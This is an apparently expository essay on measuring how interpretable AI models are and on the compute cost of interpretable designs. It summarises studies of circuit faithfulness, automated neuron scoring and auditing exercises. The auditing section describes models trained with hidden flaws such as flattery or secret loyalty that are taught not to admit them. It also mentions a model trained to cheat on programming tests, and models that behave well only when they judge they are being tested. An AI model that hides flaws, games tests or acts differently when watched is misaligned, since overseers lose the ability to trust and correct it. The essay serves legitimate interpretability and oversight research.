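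These tests show that a circuit can be small, readable and accurate on its task but still misdescribe the model. They do not show that the models are unreadable, and Drori draws no conclusion against sparse training. His search set removed nodes to zero, while OpenAI's set them to their average values. He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the "he" or "she" task needed about 100 nodes.

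Normalisation explains part of the problem. Removing nodes shrinks a layer's activations, and the normalisation step then scales up the rest, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori prevented this by fixing the scale at its value in the full model, circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

Removed parts may also have had effects that normally cancel each other out. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who had seen similar results suggested letting an adversary choose which unwanted nodes to switch off. A circuit would pass only if it still worked under the most damaging choice.

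Gao and colleagues at OpenAI state that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test, causal scrubbing. This test requires that a supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has on ordinary text without affecting the result, and that values with supposedly the same meaning are interchangeable. They did find that removing a circuit ruins performance on the task, which shows that its nodes matter but not that they have the roles the circuit suggests.

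A more careful search can find circuits that matter for the right task. Zhang limited the effect of normalisation and trained each circuit to copy the model's decisions, including its mistakes. To check the results, Zhang removed 70% of the image classifier's weights without retraining, then restored some of the removed weights, all from the original model's circuit for one class. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes, compared with at most 42% when Zhang restored the same number of weights elsewhere. Accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% after the weights were restored. The test shows that the circuits contain weights each class depends on, but it doesn't show that anyone understands how the circuits work.

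### Rules for individual weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed one weight at a time from the full model instead of searching for circuits. Their test of short rules, which gave the 15% figure for OpenAI's sparse model, concerns when a weight matters across all kinds of text, not how it helps with a chosen task.

For each weight, a language model read the places that accounted for 90% of the change in predictions and wrote about 100 candidate rules as short programs, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". A rule could apply to at most half of the text. Its score was the smaller of two numbers:

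score = min(R, 1 − R′)

R is the share of the damage undone by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and R′ is the share undone by restoring it only where the rule does not apply. A rule that picks places at random scores no more than about 0.5, and the pass mark was 0.75.

Choosing the best of 100 rules is also a search, so some will pass by luck. The researchers therefore tested each chosen rule on new text and then on ten more samples. The strictest test required a weight's average score to pass reliably.

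| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them vary. Drori's sparse model has 1.6 times the dense model's rate in the first column and 6.4 times in the last. Replacing the language model that writes the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order. The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, while an earlier abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gave 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. The study is good evidence that sparse models are more readable by this test, but no single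 percentage measures the size of the difference.

Some of the detail would be hard to see at a coarser level. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and the rules for its nine incoming weights include separate ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Scores can also depend heavily on the kind of rule allowed. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use the previous eight tokens.

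Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count the zero weights as trivially interpretable and conclude that most of a sparse model's weights have explanations. That total is uninformative, because a network in which 99% of the weights are zero would score 99% even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights.

The positive result is compatible with Drori's criticism, though it comes partly from his own models. Many individual weights can have a clear use even if the search for circuits combines them in ways the full model does not. The rules can't replace a faithful circuit because they only cover when a weight matters and leave out what it computes. Most of them use only one token, while the behaviour a developer cares about usually depends on much more.

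### Whether unreadable computation moves elsewhere

If superposition helps a model of a given size, preventing it should raise the loss. If a designer requires readable parts and the loss stays the same with no increase in size, the model may still be doing the unreadable computation in a place or form that the score does not measure. The score would then improve without the model becoming easier to understand, and people might trust it more than a model they knew to be opaque. The standard example is softmax linear units with normalisation, which may hide features among weak activations.

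The argument does not apply to every readable model. If a designer adds neurons, the features can move into them, and training may find a different solution that is equally good and easier to read. The argument is therefore a reason for suspicion when k is close to 1, and a weaker one when the designer has used extra compute to make the model readable.

OpenAI's sparse models have a very large k, so the argument gives little reason to expect hidden computation in them. The evidence is mixed. As weights became sparser, nodes became less like on/off switches, which suggests that some of the complexity moved from the connections into the strength of the signals, which circuit size doesn't measure. But sparser weights also made activations sparser, the opposite of what one would expect if more complicated activity were compensating for the sparser weights. The sparse models also did better on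 the single-weight test, which played no part in their training. The many weights without a rule might be doing hidden computation, or their role might be too complex for a short program to describe.

Zhang's pruned classifiers show that a score can improve even when no computation is hidden from it. At 70% sparsity, modularity had doubled and accuracy was within a few points of the original, but the circuits had slightly more nodes. The computation was as complex as before, which the modularity score did not measure.

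The clearest case of displacement comes from tools used to explain models. A cross-layer transcoder replaces a model's feedforward steps with sparse features, each of which can contribute directly to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested one on a toy logic network whose workings the researchers already knew. The transcoder rewrote a multi-step calculation as a sum of one-step calculations, which matched the network's behaviour but obscured how it reached its answers. A post about the same work presents evidence that this also happens with real language models.

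In that experiment, optimising for sparsity distorted the explanation but did not change the model. The result shows that optimising for simple parts can produce a misleading explanation, but not that a language model trained to be readable will have hidden computation. Researchers can check for hidden computation with a score that the designers did not optimise. For a model trained to have sparse weights, they could use the single-weight test or check its circuits on unfamiliar inputs.

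## Scores based on what people or other models can do

Structural scores can improve without a model becoming easier to understand, as they did for Zhang's pruned image classifiers. Another method tests a reader, either a person or a language model, who studies part of the model and then answers questions with known answers. The score reflects how often the reader is right, so it depends on the reader as well as the model.

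### Ratings and matching tests

The simplest test is to ask people whether they can interpret a neuron, as Anthropic did in its blinded ratings of softmax linear units. People can believe they understand a neuron when they don't, so a matching test checks their understanding by asking them to predict what the neuron responds to.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used a matching test on nine image-recognition networks. For each unit (a neuron or a similar part), participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, and judged which of two new images activated it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The study covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. Of those responses, 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

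The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, an old design with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The networks classified photographs with about 60% to 85% accuracy, but participants scored about 80% on every network, and no modern network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

Even 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the most and least activating in the collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme images, scores dropped sharply.

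The chance level may also be higher than 50%. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran the test on two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about what the unit responds to. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 because they could still rule out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples.

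In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new chance levels leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. But dividing each network's gain over chance by the largest possible gain gives about 57% for both. The test therefore doesn't show which network is more interpretable.

Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the part of a new image that they expected to activate a feature, instead of asking them to choose between two images. They analysed responses from 377 people and scored each model on a scale where chance is 50. An ordinary classifier scored 86, while four newer general-purpose models of the same size scored between 71 and 80. Interpretability did not correlate with performance on other tasks, although a comparison of six models could easily miss a correlation. People were most confident about the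 features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest score, so confidence ratings alone would have been misleading.

Matching tests can compare a constrained model with its baseline if researchers sample both models in the same way and measure the chance level for each. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Testing a sample costs much less. Colin and colleagues paid about 440 people $2.95 each, or roughly $1,300 in total. The scores should change little over time, since people's ability to compare images doesn't improve much from year to year.

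### Explanations that a language model writes and grades

A language model can do the reader's work at a much larger scale. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, used a typical procedure on 100 random neurons from each model:

1. Collect the passages of text that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Ask a language model to describe what these passages have in common.
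3. Give the language model the description and 20 new passages, and ask which ones activate the neuron. Ten do and ten don't.
4. Average the share of correct answers over all the neurons. Guessing gives 0.5.

Researchers call this kind of scoring "detection". In a variant called "fuzzing", the grader sees passages with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the description. In "simulation", the grader predicts the neuron's activity on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

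Korznikov and colleagues trained a small language model on simple stories, allowing only the eight most active neurons in each feedforward step to affect the output. They compared it with dense models trained on the same text.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.87 |
| Dense, with the same loss | 1,024 | 0.61 |
| Dense, with the same width | 8,192 | 0.67 |

The comparison gives readability scores for both a constrained model and a baseline of equal capability, which few studies do. It also allows a rough estimate of the compute penalty, k. Excluding the vocabulary weights, the sparse model has about 5.7 times as many weights as the dense model with the same loss, so k is about 5.7 if every multiplication is counted. It could be much lower on hardware that skips inactive neurons.

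#### Networks with random weights also score well

A high score doesn't show that a model has learned the features being described. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then had Llama 3.1 70B explain and grade 100 latents from each autoencoder.

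The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest. As a further control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance. So the scores showed when there was nothing consistent to describe, but not whether the network had learned anything.

A likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which word it received. The latents from random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, which makes them easy to describe. In trained networks, latents from later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract features, but the score does not account for abstraction. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is poor evidence that sparse autoencoders have found learned features, not that they fail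 to find them.

A constraint could likewise raise a model's score by making its neurons respond to single words. Korznikov and colleagues inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found some that respond to broader concepts, such as loud sounds or the moral at the end of a story. But they compared their model only with trained dense models and random guessing. Comparing it with an untrained copy would show how much of the 0.87 score comes from the architecture alone.

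#### Shortcuts and unstable scores

A grader can also score well without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public database of explained features. In 91% of the passages that activated a feature, the most activating token was exactly in the centre. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the centre token was marked scored 0.979, while the language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.838.

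Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. With marks placed at random in the inactive passages, the rule's score fell to 0.880. The language models rarely seemed to use the shortcut, though only a few items could show whether they had. Chen still recommends reporting each score next to that of the best rule that ignores the explanation. Another check is to shuffle the descriptions. On passages without the shortcut, one grader's predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.331 when it had the right descriptions and 0.013 when it had the wrong ones.

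Scores also depend on the details of the procedure. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of passages, the model that wrote the explanations and their wording. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the sparse autoencoder. For most metrics, the ten best features from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance.

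Average scores varied less than individual scores. One model's average detection score ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections. The gap of 0.26 between the sparse model and its dense baseline is much larger, so the scoring procedure probably doesn't explain it, although the two studies calculated their scores slightly differently.

Automated scoring works on any model with neurons or latents, including a constrained model and its baseline. It is cheaper than paying people, but it still takes money and time. For that reason, *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which tested another design that limits how many neurons are active, scored every neuron in only one of its models.

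#### The same model with a better grader

Automated scores change over time because the graders improve. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that larger graders gave higher scores to the same explanations. A larger model also wrote better explanations, though this benefit levelled off. Korznikov and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so a current model would probably give their neurons higher scores.

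Suppose 60% of a constrained model's neurons have a correct description, compared with 20% of its baseline's. This year's grader is right 85% of the time when the description is correct and 50% of the time when it isn't. Next year's grader is right 95% of the time when the description is correct and still 50% of the time when it isn't. The models and descriptions stay the same.

| Model | Score with this year's grader | Score with next year's grader |
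|---|---|---|
| Constrained model | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Baseline | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The constrained model looks more interpretable next year, although it hasn't changed. Comparing its new score with the baseline's old one would overstate the difference. Grading both with next year's model helps, but the difference still grows from 0.14 to 0.18. In this example, the ratio of their scores above chance stays at 3 because the better grader raises both by the same proportion. If next year's model also writes better descriptions, that ratio can change.

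This drift is an error only if the score is supposed to measure the model alone. If the score is supposed to measure how much a developer can find out about the model with the tools available, a better reader is real progress. However, an AI reader might eventually understand descriptions that people can't follow, and the score would then no longer measure whether people can understand the model.

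### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

An explanation can be tested by whether it helps someone predict the model's answer to a new input. This is harder than matching a neuron's activity, which a description can do without helping anyone predict what the model will do. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the new answer. It then predicts again with an explanation of the original answer, and any improvement measures the explanation's value. The predictor is often a language model, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tested human users.

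Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest one possible:

G = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation, and A₁ is its accuracy with the explanation. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, G is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

The researchers tested 18 language models that explained their own answers to questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. G ranged from 11% to 37%. But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

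When Mayne and colleagues replaced the model's explanations with ones written by other models that had given the same answer, G fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on access to the model, and a plausible argument for an answer was nearly as useful to the predictor as the model's own explanation.

#### Interpretability tools add nothing to the transcript

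*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that read a model's activations help with such predictions. The researchers first searched ordinary conversations for odd behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the output range of a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

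The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, received a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. It could also use sparse autoencoders or one of two tools that describe activations in ordinary language. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same result.

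The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. An interpretable design might do better, since a circuit shows how one part affects the next, as OpenAI's nested-list circuit did.

This test can compare a constrained model with its baseline, provided the researcher measures how much better people or other models predict each model's behaviour with an explanation than without one. Otherwise, a model whose behaviour is easy to guess would look interpretable. Each investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost about $1.90 in fees for the AI investigator, and a full evaluation run cost about $3,300, not counting the compute to run the tested model.

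The score can fall as predictors improve, even if the model and its explanation stay the same. Suppose a better predictor reaches 85% without the explanation and 88% with it. G is then 20%, down from 30% in the earlier example. Better predictors may also respond differently to the same explanation. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and found that the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which trusted confident claims that were often wrong.

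### Practical tasks

The most demanding tests measure whether access to a model's internals helps someone do a job. They are also the most direct, because they compare that person's results with those of the best method that ignores the internals.

#### Finding a planted flaw

In an auditing exercise, one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and another tries to find it. In an early exercise with human auditors, three of four teams found the flaw, which was a hidden objective. People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so researchers now often use AI agents.

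In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to admit to them. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, and did not use the tested model's internals. Tools that did use the internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

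Karvonen and colleagues suggest why tools that help find planted flaws did not help with natural behaviour. Training a narrow flaw into a model often leaves concepts active that are unrelated to the current prompt, and a tool can pick these out. Something in the prompt itself usually causes natural behaviour, so the active concepts don't stand out as unrelated.

Researchers could plant the same flaw in a constrained model and its baseline, but they would have to plant it equally well in both. In *AuditBench*, average success across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending only on how the researchers had trained the models. Both models would also have to be capable enough to show the flaw, which rules out most of today's weight-sparse transformers. The test also takes many runs, since 16 attempts on each of 56 models require 896 investigations for each set of tools.

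A better investigator will find more flaws, but its advantage from internal access could grow or shrink. It might find most flaws by chatting with the model, leaving little for other tools to add. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often failed to use good evidence. On a model trained to cheat on programming tests, sparse autoencoders revealed features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A more capable agent might have recognised that these features were relevant.

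#### Steering a behaviour

Another practical task is steering what a model writes, as Guide Labs did with its concepts. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used steering to check whether automated interpretability scores predict usefulness. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and scored each one on how well a language model could explain its latents and how well those latents steered the text.

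The rank correlation between the autoencoders' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30. For two autoencoders chosen at random, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation disappeared when the researchers selected the features that steered best.

Steering is easy to test and works on both constrained and ordinary models. But a language model usually judges the results, so the scores change when the judge does. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt already gave more fluent text than steering in Guide Labs' tests, and this method improves as models get better at following instructions.

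### Whether useful results show understanding

Task-based scores are useful because they measure what a developer hopes to gain by accepting a higher k. The designer also doesn't control the correct answers. A small circuit can misrepresent the model and still get a good structural score, but a wrong explanation should eventually lead to a wrong prediction or a missed flaw. Comparing the results with those of a simpler method also exposes tools that seem informative but add nothing.

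Karvonen and colleagues made such a comparison using four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a model's odd behaviour. They described only the behaviour to older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The original researchers did not need the tool to think of possible causes, though it may have helped them choose between those causes.

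One objection is that these scores measure usefulness on the chosen tasks, which is different from understanding. The best tool in *AuditBench* found flaws without giving any insight into how the model produced them, and the best features for steering were no easier to explain than the others. Understanding can also be useless for a particular task. OpenAI's researchers understood the circuit that closes strings in detail, but that knowledge would not help an auditor find a secret loyalty. A developer who optimised for a few tasks might produce a model that makes those tasks easier but is no more readable elsewhere.

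This objection is strongest against a score from a single task and weakest against prediction on unfamiliar inputs, where someone who understands the mechanism should have an advantage. Even there, researchers need to know the right answer, so the available tests use questions that anyone could settle by running the model. Developers would most like help with questions they can't settle that way, such as whether a model behaved well only because it classified the situation as a likely test. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a tool's failure on the easier questions suggests it would also fail on the harder ones. Success would be weaker evidence that the tool can handle the harder questions, because those may depend on parts of the model that the test didn't cover.

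## Whether the gap can be tracked over time

A single value of k describes one design in one year. Developers considering interpretable designs would also want to know whether k is falling, which requires repeating the measurement with everything except the designs held constant.

The rule for choosing the baseline has to stay the same from year to year, because a weaker baseline lowers k. The text has to stay the same too, because some text is easier to predict, and so does the compute range, because k can change with scale. For example, if Guide Labs' fits are right, a lab that tested the same concept layer at 10^20 FLOPs one year and 10^21 the next would report a 28% improvement even though its method had not changed.

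A useful series also has to record k at a fixed interpretability score, such as an average circuit of 1,000 edges, because a designer can lower k by making the model less interpretable. If the score depends on a reader, the same reader should grade every year's models.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline is one training recipe, such as the best public one of 2026, that researchers keep using in later years. A moving baseline is the best ordinary recipe available in the year of the measurement. In the invented example below, an interpretable design starts with a k of 100. Each year it becomes four times as efficient, while ordinary designs become three times as efficient.

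| Year | k against the 2026 baseline | k against that year's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 100 |
| 2027 | 25 | 75 |
| 2028 | 6.3 | 56 |
| 2029 | 1.6 | 42 |

Measured against the fixed 2026 baseline, interpretable designs are improving quickly, and by 2030 this design would need less compute than that baseline. Measured against the moving baseline, the design is catching up slowly, and a developer who chose it in 2029 would still need 42 times as much compute as a competitor. If both kinds of design improved at the same rate, the first column would still fall and the second would stay at 100.

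The choice of baseline can determine whether progress appears at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with the same methods but increasing amounts of compute. The efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of about 2 when measured against dense transformers. The growth relative to LSTMs comes entirely from larger compute budgets, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with compute.

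An interpretable design could benefit from the same effect. If it scales better than an old fixed baseline, its k will fall every year that researchers test it at a larger budget, even if nobody improves it. Testing at the same budgets every year prevents this.

#### Why the series needs new training runs

Measuring k once and then adjusting it for each published improvement in training methods would take less compute than measuring it repeatedly. That would work only if the gains from separate improvements multiplied, and the combined gain can be smaller than their product. Between the LSTM and the modern transformer, the combined gain was 7.9, while the product was 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues also found a combined gain of 1.33 for four later improvements to the transformer, compared with a product of 3.55. This second shortfall is less certain, because individual training curves gave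 a combined gain of 2.7.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest an explanation by analogy with cars. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Replacing one modern part at a time with an old one therefore exaggerates how much each part contributes.

An optimizer that makes ordinary transformers 1.4 times as efficient might help a weight-sparse transformer more, or not at all. Researchers have to retrain the interpretable design with the new methods to find out. If they use a moving baseline, they also have to retrain the ordinary transformer.

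### Converting a penalty to a delay

A delay is easier to picture than a ratio of compute. If effective compute grows g times a year, it grows k-fold in t years, where g^t = k. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln k / ln g

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1 times a year. At that rate, a penalty of 100 equals a delay of about 3.3 years, and a penalty of 1.06 equals about two weeks.

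The 4.1 figure covers only physical compute, the operations that developers pay for. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. Effective compute grows faster because algorithms and data also improve.

Estimates of this software progress vary widely:

- Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a rate of 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023.
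- Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is 2.8 times a year.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 times a year from the falling price of running open models, so its figure concerns inference more than training.
- Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.
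- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure from the models that reached each capability level with the least compute.

Multiplying physical growth by software progress gives g. The table shows the delay for several combinations.

| Growth in effective compute (g) | k = 1.06 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 (older estimate, compute only) | 15 days | 1.6 years | 3.3 years | 4.9 years |
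| 5 (latest estimate, compute only) | 13 days | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 15 (with software at 3 times a year) | 8 days | 10 months | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 50 (with software at 10 times a year) | 5 days | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 300 (with software at 60 times a year) | 4 days | 5 months | 10 months | 1.2 years |

Small penalties mean short delays at any of these rates. For large penalties, the delay depends heavily on g. At a k of 100, Ho's range alone gives delays from ten months to two years.

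#### What the conversion assumes

The right g depends on the question. Suppose a company trains an interpretable model today with a frontier budget and the latest methods, and wants to know how long ago frontier models had the same capabilities. The full g applies, because the frontier advanced through both compute and software. If the company wants to know when an interpretable model will match today's frontier, only improvements that also work for interpretable designs count. If no future software improvement carries over, g is the growth in physical compute alone, and a k of 100 means waiting 2.9 years instead of 1.2.

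The formula also assumes that k is the same at frontier scale as in the experiments, and that g and k are measured against the same baseline. If software progress were measured against LSTMs but the penalty against transformers, g would be too high and the estimated delay too short.

Growth in physical compute may not stay constant either. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If growth in physical compute then slowed from a factor of 5 to 3.6 a year, the compute-only delay for a k of 100 would rise from 2.9 to 3.6 years. Developers could avoid the slowdown by using more chips at once.

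### Why the published figures do not form a trend

The penalties published so far do not show how the gap has changed over time, because they come from different designs, and no group has repeated an earlier group's measurement with a newer version of the same design. The penalty was near 1 for softmax linear units in 2022, 10 for the autoencoder inserted into GPT-4 in 2024, and 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse transformers in 2025. In 2026 it was about 1 for concept layers and sparsely gated neurons.

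The models also differ in size, with up to 50 billion weights in Anthropic's softmax linear unit models and at most about a billion in OpenAI's sparse models. The readability scores have no common unit, since one team counted neurons people could interpret, another counted edges in circuits, and a third measured how well concepts matched their names.

Whether the gap can be tracked over time may depend most on how each figure was calculated. The figure for softmax linear units comes from comparing model sizes, and the GPT-4 figure describes a substitute for a single layer. The range for weight-sparse transformers is a rough estimate that may mostly reflect compute used to multiply by zeros.

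### A penalty that researchers have measured repeatedly

The closest precedent for tracking this gap is the compute gap between diffusion and autoregressive language models. Diffusion, which Steerling-8B uses, also constrains a model's design, and developers accept it mainly to generate several tokens at once. In 2025, Nie and colleagues found that diffusion models needed about 16 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. Later groups repeated the experiment with the same training text and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and similar budgets.

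*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the factor of 16 and reduced it to 14 with a better training loss. It also measured two other types of diffusion model, which needed 23 and 32 times as much compute as the baseline.

In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues trained about 1,700 models and reduced the compute gap to as little as a factor of 3 (*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*). They changed one thing at a time, which shows where the reduction came from.

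| Diffusion model | k at 10^20 FLOPs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text at once, old scoring | 17.8 | – |
| The same trained models, new scoring | 12.8 | Measurement |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 | Design and constraint |
| Separate networks for finished and hidden text | 7.8 | Design |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 | Constraint |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 | Constraint |

The old score was an upper limit on the loss, averaged over random orders of filling in the hidden tokens. The new score is the exact loss for the order the model uses when it writes, which starts with the token it is most confident about. This change lowered k by more than a quarter without any new training.

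The block size affects how strict the constraint is. A model can produce up to 32 tokens in one step with blocks of 32 but only 4 with blocks of 4, and with blocks of one it would write one token at a time, like an autoregressive model. Measured in multiples, more than half of the fall from 17.8 to 3.0 comes from reducing the block size from 32 to 4, and that reduction gives up some of the speed that makes diffusion attractive.

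A falling penalty for interpretable models could have the same three causes: a new way of measuring, a better design, or a less interpretable model. Block size is a known number, so anyone can see when Wang and colleagues relaxed the constraint. Readability is much harder to measure, so a designer could make a model less readable without noticing.

#### How large a change has to be

In the repeated measurements, k also varied between labs. With the same improved training loss and the old scoring, Sahoo's group got 14 and Wang's got 17.8, a difference of about 27%. Wang and colleagues point out that the two groups used different versions of the transformer. A drop of that size in a yearly series could simply mean that a different lab made the measurement.

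The value of k also depends on how it is read off the curves. Wang and colleagues located the diffusion model's loss on the baseline's curve, within the range they had tested, and got 12.8 for the model that handles the whole text at once. Extending the diffusion curve until it reached the baseline's loss, as Nie's group had done, gave 10.5. The two values refer to different baseline budgets, which probably explains most of the difference, judging by the fitted exponents.

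The gap persisted at a larger scale. Wang and colleagues trained some of the designs with 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, three times the largest budget in the fits. All the losses were about 1.1% higher than predicted, but the differences between the designs were almost exactly as predicted.

But loss gives an incomplete comparison. Sahoo and colleagues trained four models with 1.7 billion weights each. After further training on mathematics, the type of diffusion model that needed 23 times the baseline's compute solved 65.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 62.9% for the autoregressive model. The autoregressive model did better on all six multiple-choice benchmarks.

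### Delays measured directly

Researchers also regularly measure how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. The lag is the time since a closed model first performed as well as the best open model does now, so they can estimate it without knowing anyone's training compute.

Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models were three months behind on average. In May 2026, it estimated an average lag of four months for the period since January. By October 2026, open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

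Because the last of these numbers covers a single subject, they don't establish that the lag is growing steadily. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months for the same subject in August, and describes the gap as closing. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

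The formula for delays also gives only a rough conversion from scores to time. In May 2026, the average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points. The frontier has been advancing by 14 points a year, so that gap should equal a lag of about seven months, but the measured lag was four months. This may be because the formula assumes smooth growth, while the frontier jumps when companies release new models.

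The lag also does not isolate the effect of making a model open, because developers' budgets differ. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers of open models combined. If small companies built most interpretable models, their lag would likewise reflect small budgets as well as the models' design.

### A readability score in successive system cards

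OpenAI has started a series of measurements of how readable its models' written reasoning is. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, promise that the company will report monitorability in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models, as long as monitoring their reasoning remains an important part of its safety strategy. A system card is the document that describes a model's safety tests. OpenAI has also added results to the cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and has published most of the test data and the scoring code.

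OpenAI later had to correct how it chose questions for some of its tests. These tests compare a model's answers with and without an intervention, such as a hint, and check whether a monitor can detect the effect, so they need questions on which the intervention has one. OpenAI originally kept every question on which the intervention seemed to have the intended effect, including many where the difference was due to chance. It now uses 60% of the model's answers to decide whether the effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score.

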